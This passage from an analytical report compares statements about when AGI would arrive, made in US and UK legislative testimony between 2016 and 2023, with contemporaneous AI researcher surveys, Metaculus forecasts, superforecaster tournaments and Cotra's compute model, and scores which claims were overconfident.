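| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | None | 8 years too late |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years too late | 4 years too late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | 4 years too late | 5 years too late |
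| Write a history essay that would get high marks at high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | None | 2 years too late |
| Beat the best players at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 | At least 3 years too early | Not yet due in early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2026 at the latest | At least 25 years too late | At least 1 year too late |

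The 2016 forecasts look good for the first few years. Of the 32 tasks, Alexander counted six that researchers had expected too early and six too late. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and found that the score would have been worse if researchers had expected every task to take 50% longer.

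That score is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers judged the overall pace well but showed little ability to tell which tasks AI would achieve first. Levermore's method probably understates their skill a little, because it rounded many of their probabilities down. But Alexander found a similar weakness in the 2022 survey, where the order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks was almost unrelated to the actual order.

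Whether the essay-writing forecast was exactly right also depends on which answers one uses. The median answer from people asked for a year was 2023. People asked about the next ten years gave a median chance of only 25% that AI would succeed by 2026, and the combined forecast was 2026. The date of achievement is also disputable, since Levermore judged that AI had not yet met the standard in February 2023.

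The *Angry Birds* forecast is hard to judge for a different reason. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year by trying. No AI system had beaten the best human players by early 2023, but perhaps no leading laboratory had seriously tried, so the researchers could still have been right that it was feasible.

The 2022 forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine of the tasks earlier than researchers expected and none later. AI had already achieved some of these tasks before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but researchers in 2022 expected AI to reach that standard in 2027. Respondents might have assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder. But that would not explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved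 within months of the survey, which they had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that researchers tend to turn their impression of a task's difficulty into a number of years, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. "About seven years" for writing a school essay was a very accurate answer in 2016 but would have been far off in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this pattern. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six years if researchers had given the same number both times.

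The largest errors were about mathematics. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants around 2050 and to routinely produce publishable theorems around 2059. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, a far harder task than the Putnam, whose problems have known solutions. Even the 2023 panel expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which implies that the mathematical solution would come in the 2040s or later.

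But these errors don't show that the forecasts for HLMI were equally inaccurate. Levermore found that progress up to early 2023 had been faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, but slower in games and robotics. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including surgery and electrical wiring, so its date depends on the slowest area of progress. Most definitions of AGI that legislators heard did not require AI to do every physical task, so AI could meet them well before it reached HLMI.

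## What forecasting platforms, superforecasters and models said

Forecasting platforms, unlike the surveys of AI researchers, track each forecaster's accuracy. On Metaculus, anyone can give a probability for an event, or a probability distribution over dates, and revise it at any time. The site combines these into a community forecast, usually a median that gives more weight to recent entries, and scores each person once the outcome is known.

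Pooling forecasts helps because people's errors partly cancel out. But Metaculus accepts forecasts from everyone, so its median isn't an expert consensus, as a commenter on *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions* pointed out. Its crowds can also be small. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 259 AI questions a quarter of the way through their lifetimes, when the typical question had 39 predictions in one part of the site and only 12 in another.

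In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. If a contract costs 50 cents, someone who thinks the event 60% likely can expect to gain 10 cents by buying it. That 20% return is excellent over a month, but over 30 years it comes to about 0.6% a year, less than many savings accounts pay. An informed trader therefore has little reason to correct a wrong price on a distant event. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that runs until 2100, has attracted only about two dozen traders.

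Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, but delay weakens their incentives too. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may have to wait until then for a score, and may never get one. Metaculus annulled the question *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts*, which had a median of August 2032, so nobody who answered it will learn how well they did.

### The gap before 2020

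No witness at the 2016 hearings could have cited a Metaculus forecast for AGI. The platform's first question on the subject was apparently *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), which opened on 1 December, after the Commons hearing in May and one day after Senator Cruz's hearing.

The question of whether parity would arrive before 2040 had been open for a year and a half when Tim Persons and Greg Brockman testified in June 2018. It had about 2,800 forecasters by November 2025, but presumably far fewer in 2018. Because it covered only one deadline, a member of Congress could have learned from it how likely forecasters thought parity was by then, but not when they expected it.

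The question belonged to a series that Metaculus introduced in *When will AI arrive?* (2017). The series began with 16 questions, on subjects from self-driving taxis to robot football. To reach parity, a machine had to beat three capable people in a very general exam. Metaculus hoped eventually to weight forecasts by each person's track record, which it thought people could build only by getting well-defined questions right. Building one takes years, so in 2018 the platform had little evidence about who was good at forecasting AI.

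Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) drew 170 forecasters, whose final median was November 2026. It resolved in July 2021, more than five years earlier. The forecasters had given a 25% chance of that happening by March 2023. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had also expected simple Python programming in 2026, so although Metaculus scores its forecasters, they were no more accurate than the experts on this question.

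### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus opened its two main AGI questions in 2020: *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January and *When will the first general AI system be devised* on 23 August. For each, forecasters predict when developers will announce a single system that can pass four tests.

To count as weakly general AI, a system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A typical graduate could do all four. To count as general AI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car. Neither set of tests requires AI to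 be able to do most people's jobs.

The medians below come from different dates because the two questions attracted attention at different times.

| Date | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Weakly general AI | About 2051 |
| August 2020 | Weakly general AI | 2032 |
| 2020 | General AI | Roughly 50 years away |
| October 2021 | Weakly general AI | As late as 2047 |
| Before the falls of 2022 | General AI | About 2057 |
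| 31 October 2022 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| 31 October 2022 | General AI | 2040 |
| March 2023 | Weakly general AI | 2 years away |
| March 2023 | General AI | 10 years away |
| July 2023 | Weakly general AI | January 2026 |
| February 2025 | General AI | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | Weakly general AI | May 2027 |
| June 2026 | General AI | November 2032 |
| December 2026 | General AI | April 2030 |

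Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) put the July 2023 median about 25 years earlier than the first median, and the early 2020 figure is inferred from that difference. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* recorded the low of 2032 and the later high of 2047.

The median for weakly general AI moved 19 years earlier, then 15 years later, then 19 years earlier again, in less than three years. News explains some of this movement. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and a run of impressive language and image models came out in 2022. The shift to later dates in 2021 is harder to explain. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* remembered steady, important results that year that should, if anything, have supported early dates. Changes in who was forecasting may be part of the explanation.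 About 60 people joined within a few days in spring 2022, enlarging the group by around a fifth.

In the same discussion, one person extended the median's fall since the start of 2022 in a straight line and got an AGI arrival date of 31 October 2023. Nobody seems to have taken this seriously, but it illustrates the risk of treating a falling median as a countdown. In March 2023 the crowd expected AGI in "two years", but the question was still open in July 2025. A system has to pass all four tests itself, and someone has to test it, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that AI was less capable than people had expected.

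According to Metaculus, about 1,900 people had forecast on the general AI question by early December 2026. Over the previous 22 months, the median forecast date had moved more than two years later and then returned to where it started. On the older parity question, the community gave a 96% chance in November 2025, up from about 60% in 2022.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to motivate careful forecasts on questions that might not resolve in the participants' lifetimes. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and 89 experts. Over four months they forecast alone and in teams, and explained their reasoning. The institute designed the rewards to encourage both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

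Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the answers to two questions about AGI. The first was when an "advanced AI" that could pass four tests would exist. The second was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave evidence to the House of Lords in 2017, would have affirmed by a given year that AGI existed. Naming a judge avoids arguments about definitions, but it means forecasters must partly predict Bostrom's judgment.

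| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date of advanced AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035 to 2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029 to 2097) |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029 to 2100) |

On the day forecasting closed, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040, 20 years before the superforecasters' date for advanced AI. The gap reflects a disagreement about AI rather than different definitions. Both questions required a two-hour Turing test, expert knowledge and interview-level programming. The fourth test was a video game in the tournament and the model car on Metaculus, and the car is probably harder. Some of these numbers come from small groups, however. Only five AI experts and between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question.

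A survey after the tournament gives another reason for caution. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that world economic output would, in some year before 2070, exceed its previous annual record by more than 15%, and the chance of the same thing before 2100. The probability for 2100 cannot be lower, because that period includes all the years before 2070. Yet the superforecasters gave 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, and the experts gave 16% and 10%. Only the first question used the label "transformative AI", which may have been enough to change the answers. The survey offered no rewards, so people probably took less care over it than over the tournament. Still, even skilled forecasters apparently had no settled view of such distant events.

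Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, thought AGI was much more likely to arrive soon. In late 2022 its members put the chance of AGI at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. After a meeting on 21 January, Samotsvety (2023) published new estimates from eight members of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. For these estimates, AGI meant a system that could pass for human in a Turing test against someone in the top 5% for knowledge who could consult experts.

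The average of the eight members' median dates was 2041, so the group's estimate had risen from about a one in three chance by 2042 to roughly an even chance within a few months. This was a considerable change, although the group described its earlier numbers as "a bit lower" than the new ones. Members said they had thought more about how progress might go year by year and had spent time using the latest systems. Their medians still varied widely, from 2034 to 2060.

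Forecasters with similar credentials produced Samotsvety's 31% by 2030 and the tournament's 1% less than three months apart. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but neither easily explains a 30-fold difference. Samotsvety warned that members who considered AI important may have been more likely to take part, and that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year. Someone addressing a legislature in early 2023 could therefore have cited superforecasters in support of very different timelines.

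### Cotra's model of computing power

In 2018 Brockman could not tell Congress how likely more computing power was to produce AGI. Two years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate when a similar technology, transformative AI, would arrive. Transformative AI means software with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

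Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She based her estimates on comparisons with biology, such as the computing a human brain does while a person grows up, or the computing evolution needed to produce brains. These amounts differ enormously, so she spread her probability across them. She then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required, and how much developers would spend. From these estimates, she calculated the probability that somebody could afford the training run by a given year.

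A simplified example shows how the model can produce dates even though the computing requirement is so uncertain. Suppose that training needs a million times more computing than anyone can now afford, and that cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets together double what is affordable every year. Twenty doublings make about a million, so the gap closes in 20 years. If the true requirement is a thousand times larger, that adds only ten more years. If doubling takes two years instead of one, the original 20 years become 40.

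In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was 2050. She moved it to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to Hadshar, her model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought the model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because developers would need time to gather data and test systems even if they could afford the computing. She thought it would understate the long-run chance, because researchers might find another way to build transformative AI.

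The institute later put some of the superforecasters' estimates into the model while keeping Cotra's estimates of the computing required. This lowered the chance by 2050 from 46% to about 20%. So people can accept Cotra's comparison with the brain and still disagree strongly about dates because they expect different prices, budgets or rates of improvement. These expectations are easier to check than claims about the nature of intelligence, and a committee could have asked witnesses about them.

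Cotra's model also influenced the forecasts that seem to support it. In the 2022 tournament, one team cited her revision, the falling Metaculus medians and the 2022 survey of AI researchers as arguments for earlier dates. Metaculus users, in turn, could read about expert surveys in the text of the weakly general AI question. Surveys, platforms and models that all moved towards 2040 were therefore less independent of each other than they would have appeared to a legislator.

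### How these forecasters have done on AI

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level of performance AI reached.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
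|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many fields | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% earns a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both easily beat members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing will change or to extend the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which supports the idea behind platforms like Metaculus. The institute also found no relationship between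 accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the results give little help in choosing between people who expected AGI in 2046 and those who expected it in 2060.

One-year forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts from a survey with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and AI reached 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. The respondents had chosen to think about AI benchmarks, so they may have known more about the subject than the tournament's superforecasters.

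In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The experts disagreed widely about mathematics, for example. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. The median for 2030 was 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave no more than 10%. Some panelists gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the 10% forecast for 2027 partly reflects that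 delay. Others argued that current AI could not do creative mathematics at all.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

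The same survey gave a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. These dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057 and about a 20% chance by 2039, whereas Metaculus gave a 96% chance of human parity before 2040. Forecasters evidently regard passing a general exam as very different from outperforming professionals across the whole economy.

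Asking what a panel will agree on lets the institute score forecasts of vague events, but it can confuse readers. For one early question, respondents estimated what share of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid". The first report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress, but someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30% even if they thought rapid progress was impossible. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected it.

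Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found the same ranking as in the tournament. Superforecasters and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer. Experience in forecasting elections and wars seems to be of limited use in forecasting AI. One likely reason is that assuming slow change works well in most fields.

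Forecasters also misjudged how soon AI would match them at forecasting. The Metaculus crowd's median date for AI to become better than people at the site's own questions had been 2032. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that teams of professional forecasters on Metaculus beat teams of the best AI systems in four successive quarters, and that their lead grew from 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025. But by November 2026, AI equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

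Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, disputes part of this. Its *Not So Fast* objected that ForecastBench, the institute's comparison of people and AI, used old human forecasts and did not let superforecasters discuss or update them as they normally would. The objection is fair, though it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests. Matching people on questions that resolve within months doesn't make AI reliable at predicting when AGI will arrive. Alexander noted that researchers don't yet know how quickly AI's accuracy declines on less conventional questions, which is also the main unknown about human forecasters.

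## How the testimony compares with forecasts made at the same time

In June 2018, Barbara Comstock told a House hearing that human-level AI was "decades away". A survey of AI researchers that had been public for a year implied about a one in four chance of it within 20 years, so her claim was overconfident by the standard of the time, regardless of what happened later. Tim Persons, who said at the same hearing that general AI was "unlikely" for decades, and Greg Brockman, who would not rule out an early arrival, were not overconfident.

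### From words to probabilities

Comparing a sentence like Comstock's with a forecast requires deciding which event the speaker meant, what probability the wording implies, and which forecasts the speaker could have known about.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the surveyed event closest to what most witnesses described. It is somewhat harder to achieve than most witnesses' definitions required, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. The survey figures therefore probably understate the chance of what a witness had in mind.

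The testimony's wording can be converted into probabilities with a scale from a 2023 survey question. In it, Grace and colleagues labelled a chance below 10% "very unlikely", 10 to 40% "unlikely", 40 to 60% even odds, 60 to 90% "likely" and anything higher "very likely". "Decades" can be taken as at least 20 years, the shortest period the plural allows. "Unlikely for decades" then means a 10 to 40% chance within 20 years. An unqualified "decades away" means a chance below 10% within 20 years, which is a generous reading because the literal meaning is no chance at all.

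Other phrases need more judgement. This report treats a single date as the year by which the speaker thought arrival was about as likely as not, and a range of dates as one the speaker thought at least 60% likely to contain the arrival date. It reads "can't rule it out" as a probability above 1% and "obviously not" as a probability below 5%.

This section compares each claim with the latest suitable forecast that was public on the day of the testimony. That excludes the 2016 survey for the 2016 hearings and the 2023 survey for the 2023 hearings, though both are still useful as checks. A claim is consistent if the forecast falls within the range the claim's wording implies, and overconfident if it falls outside.

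The surveys mostly give dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, while witnesses talked about other dates, so the comparison needs a curve to fill the gaps. The Weibull curve, a standard choice for waiting times, gives the chance of arrival within *t* years as

P(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t*/*b*)^*a*]

The scale, *b*, is the number of years by which the chance reaches 63%. The shape, *a*, controls whether arrival becomes more or less likely in each successive year. The 2016 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Only one curve passes through both points:

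*a* = ln(0.693 ÷ 0.105) ÷ ln(45 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.17

*b* = 45 ÷ 0.693^(1/*a*) ≈ 62 years

The numbers 0.693 and 0.105 are −ln 0.5 and −ln 0.9. A shape slightly above 1 means that the chance of the event in a given year, if it has not yet happened, rises slowly over time. For 2038, 22 years after the survey, (22/62)^1.17 is about 0.30, so the probability is 1 − exp(−0.30), or about 26%. The same calculation gives 8% for 2023.

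A gamma curve through the same two points, the type of curve Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers, gives almost identical results. Accounting for HLMI not having arrived by June 2018 lowers the two figures only slightly, to 25% and 6%.

The next table gives the results for all three surveys, counting 5 and 20 years from the hearings of 2018 and 2023.

| Survey and event | Shape | Scale in years | Chance within 5 years of the hearing | Chance within 20 years |
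|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, HLMI | 1.17 | 62 | 8% by 2023 | 26% by 2038 |
| 2016, full automation of labour | 1.04 | 173 | 3% by 2023 | 11% by 2038 |
| 2022, HLMI | 1.11 | 53 | 8% by 2028 | 30% by 2043 |
| 2022, full automation of labour | 1.16 | 195 | 2% by 2028 | 7% by 2043 |
| 2023, HLMI | 1.05 | 34 | 12% by 2028 | 44% by 2043 |
| 2023, full automation of labour | 0.99 | 134 | 4% by 2028 | 14% by 2043 |

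### The 2018 hearing

Persons's "unlikely" covers 10 to 40%, and the survey's 26% is near the middle of that range. The spoken "if at all" also had some support, because the survey's curve leaves about a 16% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would take more than a century or never come. Brockman's "can't confidently rule it out" fits the survey's 8% chance of HLMI by 2023, the end of the five years of computing growth he predicted. Comstock's unqualified "decades away" doesn't match the survey, because it implies less than a 10% chance by 2038.

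How well Comstock's claim matches the forecasts depends heavily on which survey question is used. The survey put the chance of full automation of labour by 2038 at only 11%, so on that question her claim was off by one percentage point, and Persons could almost have said "very unlikely". Brockman's claim holds on either question, since even a 3% chance of something so important is hard to rule out.

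The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives some reason to trust the HLMI answers more. They also asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human ability while they had worked in it. If each area kept progressing at the pace reported, reaching human ability would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for full automation of labour. This is a rough check, because success in one area, such as speech recognition, does not imply success in all of them. Nobody had these results in 2018, however, and giving the two 2016 questions equal weight still puts the chance by 2038 at about 18%.

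The choice of experts matters less than one might expect, because even a committee that heard only from the more sceptical group would have had no basis for a flat "decades away". According to Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey respondents with first degrees from North America gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 74 years, while those with first degrees from Asia gave it the same chance within 30. If both groups' forecasts follow a curve of the same shape, these medians imply a 15% chance by 2038 for the North American group and 38% for the Asian group.

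### The claims of 2016

Witnesses in 2016 could have used Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A curve through those two points, starting in 2013, gives a 41% chance by 2036. It also gives 94% by 2075, fairly close to the respondents' answer of 90%.

John Holdren and Megan Smith of the White House called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The survey forecast of 41% is much higher than that wording suggests. In their defence, that survey asked about a machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is easier than what they meant, a machine with broad intelligence at least equal to a person's. But the 2016 survey, still unpublished at the time, implied a 24% chance by 2036 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is harder than either. Only the forecast for full automation of labour,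 a 10% chance by 2036, would have roughly justified their wording.

Oren Etzioni's poll looks more favourable to the testimony, but it asked about superintelligence. Also, the share of respondents who chose a period is not the probability that any one of them would have given to superintelligence arriving in that period.

Advice can be good even when it comes with an overconfident date. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the White House report "very promising" and highlighted its recommendation of research on longer-term capabilities.

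In the Commons, Nick Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by such machines in their lifetime. If he meant human-level AI, he was giving a very low probability to something that Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought 90% likely by 2075. Even the later and stricter HLMI forecast implies a 62% chance by 2076, when the youngest people in the room might still be alive. If he meant only that machines would not revolt, none of these surveys is a fair test of his claim.

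Brockman did better at the Senate hearing that November. His written statement gives no date for general AI, but The Register reported his view that it could be "ten to a hundred years away". The width of that range was about right given the evidence, since the curve from Müller and Bostrom's survey puts about 80% of the probability between 2026 and 2116, and nearly all the rest before 2026.

### The claims of 2023

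The 2022 survey is the comparison for testimony from the summer of 2023. It put the chance of HLMI within five years at 8%, the same as the 2016 survey had implied for the five years after the 2018 hearing. Metaculus forecasts had changed much more, to a median of about 2033 for general AI, although the Metaculus criteria are easier to meet than those for HLMI.

Haniyeh Mahmoudian told the House that human-level AI was "obviously not five years" away. Most forecasters agreed that it would probably take longer, but an 8% chance of it arriving within five years is too high for "obviously", and the figure rose to 12% in the 2023 survey. Skilled forecasters also disagreed too much for almost any answer to be obvious. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance by 2030, while Samotsvety gave 31%.

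Elon Musk's estimate of "five to six years", which Ro Khanna relayed to the same hearing, was far earlier than most researchers would have chosen. The 2022 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2029 at 10%, and the 2023 survey implies 15%. However, Musk's date was only about four years earlier than the Metaculus median, and he may have had a less demanding milestone than HLMI in mind.

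Yoshua Bengio's range of "a few years to a couple of decades" runs from about 2026 to 2043. The probability of HLMI arriving in that period is only 25% in the 2022 survey and 36% in the 2023 survey. By that standard, Bengio was overconfident about an early arrival. But his definition required AI to do only most cognitive tasks, not physical work such as an electrician's. The Metaculus median, unlike the surveys, supports his estimate, since it falls in the middle of his range.

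The survey and Metaculus also give opposite results for Gary Marcus. His statement that "we're not that close" to AGI suggests that it was unlikely within ten years. This is consistent with the 2022 survey, which gave a 16% chance of HLMI by 2033, but not with Metaculus, which had roughly even odds by then. Marcus's loose figure of 50 years is also close to the survey, which implies a 62% chance by 2073.

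The claim least supported by forecasts that year came from Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". The survey implied a 4% chance of HLMI by 2025. Even after HLMI, the typical respondent in 2022 gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years (Grace et al.).

### Seventeen claims and their verdicts

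The table compares the 2016 claims with Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 2018 claims with the 2016 survey, and the 2023 claims with the 2022 survey. The last two comparisons use the surveys' HLMI forecasts. Claims are marked "late" or "early" relative to the forecast, not to what later happened.

| Date | Speaker | Role | Words | Implied chance | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
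| April 2016 | Huw Price | Academic, UK | "more likely than not, well within this century" | Over 50% by 2075 | 90% | Consistent |
| 24 May 2016 | Nick Jennings | Academic, UK | Not "during their lifetime" | Under 10% by 2076 | Over 90% | Overconfident, late, if about human-level AI |
| 24 May 2016 | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Academic, UK | Even odds by 2040 to 2050 | 50% by 2040 to 2050 | 50% by 2040 | Consistent |
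| 12 October 2016 | John Holdren and Megan Smith | Officials, US | "very unlikely" within 20 years | Under 10% by 2036 | 41% | Overconfident, late |
| 12 October 2016 | National Science and Technology Council's committee | Officials, US | "will not be achieved for at least decades" | Under 10% by 2036 | 41% | Overconfident, late |
| 30 November 2016 | Greg Brockman | Developer, US | "ten to a hundred years away" | At least 60% from 2026 to 2116 | About 80% | Consistent |
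| 26 June 2018 | Barbara Comstock | Legislator, US | "we are decades away" | Under 10% by 2038 | 26% | Overconfident, late |
| 26 June 2018 | Tim Persons | Official, US | "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all" | 10 to 40% by 2038 | 26% | Consistent |
| 26 June 2018 | Greg Brockman | Developer, US | "we can't confidently rule it out" | Over 1% by 2023 | 8% | Consistent |
| 16 May 2023 | Gary Marcus | Academic, US | "we're not that close" | 10 to 40% by 2033 | 16% | Consistent |
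| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman | Developer, US | "may take a long time. I'm not sure" | None | None needed | Too vague to judge |
| July 2023 | Elon Musk, relayed by Ro Khanna | Developer, US | "five to six years" | 40 to 60% by 2029 | 10% | Overconfident, early |
| July 2023 | Haniyeh Mahmoudian | Software company, US | "obviously not five years" | Under 5% by 2028 | 8% | Overconfident, late |
| 25 July 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | Academic, to US Senate | "a few years to a couple of decades" | At least 60% from 2026 to 2043 | 25% | Overconfident, early |
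| 25 July 2023 | Stuart Russell | Academic, US | "on the horizon" | None | None needed | Too vague to judge |
| 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei | Developer, US | "2 to 3 years", for biological dangers | Substantial risk by 2026 | No matching forecast | Cannot be judged |
| 25 July 2023 | Richard Blumenthal | Legislator, US | "perhaps just a couple of years away" | At least 10% by 2025 | 4% | Overconfident, early |

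The word "overconfident" covers mistakes of very different sizes. If the survey's probability *q* is right, a speaker who gives probability *p* should expect a Brier score worse than the survey's by (*p* − *q*)². Taking the edge of each range nearest the forecast, Mahmoudian was off by about 3 percentage points, Comstock by 16, Holdren and Smith by 31, and Jennings by at least 80. Because the difference is squared, Jennings's expected penalty is about 25 times Comstock's, and Mahmoudian's is negligible.

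### Who was overconfident

Of the 14 claims that can be judged, eight were overconfident and six were consistent with the forecasts. All four overconfident claims from 2016 and 2018 gave later dates than the forecasts, while three of the four from 2023 gave earlier ones. The surveys changed little between the two periods, so the shift came mostly from the testimony. ChatGPT's release is the obvious explanation, though the committees had also invited different people.

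Officials and legislators made the most overconfident claims, four out of five, compared with two out of five for academics and two out of four for people from companies. These numbers are small, and Comstock may have been repeating Persons's written statement, so the claims may not all be independent. But officials and legislators usually simplify what experts tell them, and summaries tend to lose the uncertainty first. The one claim in this group that was not overconfident came from Persons, who kept the word "unlikely".

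One of the three British claims was overconfident, compared with seven of the eleven made to Congress or by the White House. There are too few claims to support a comparison between countries.

Only three of the 14 claims came with a citation to a survey. Price and Cotton-Barratt cited one and stayed close to its results. The White House committee cited Müller and Bostrom's survey later in its report but made a much more confident claim than the survey's results supported. The other speakers cited no forecast of AGI when they discussed timing.

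The omission is most striking at the 2018 hearing, where nobody mentioned the survey aloud even though it could have helped with two requests made there. Brockman urged Congress to rely on "forecasts rather than intuition", and Bill Foster asked the witnesses to tell him afterwards where to find the best information on how quickly AI would arrive, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

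All six consistent claims included a hedge, a probability or a wide range, while five of the eight overconfident claims were flat statements. This is partly because the method assigns a narrow range to any flat statement. One should also expect this pattern when the evidence does not support a narrow range.

### Can vague words be scored?

Interpreting Comstock's "decades away" as "under 10% by 2038" may overstate her confidence. She gave no probability in her opening statement, and people often leave out hedges in speech. If she meant "probably decades away", her claim was as sound as Persons's.

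The verdict on Comstock's "we are decades away" rests entirely on treating an unhedged sentence as more confident than a hedged one, not on the length of time. Reading "decades" as 30 years instead of 20 makes the claim harder to defend, since the 2016 survey implies a 37% chance of HLMI by 2048. Judging the sentence as she said it seems fair for a public record, because members who heard it had no way to know about a doubt she didn't express. She may have privately been less certain.

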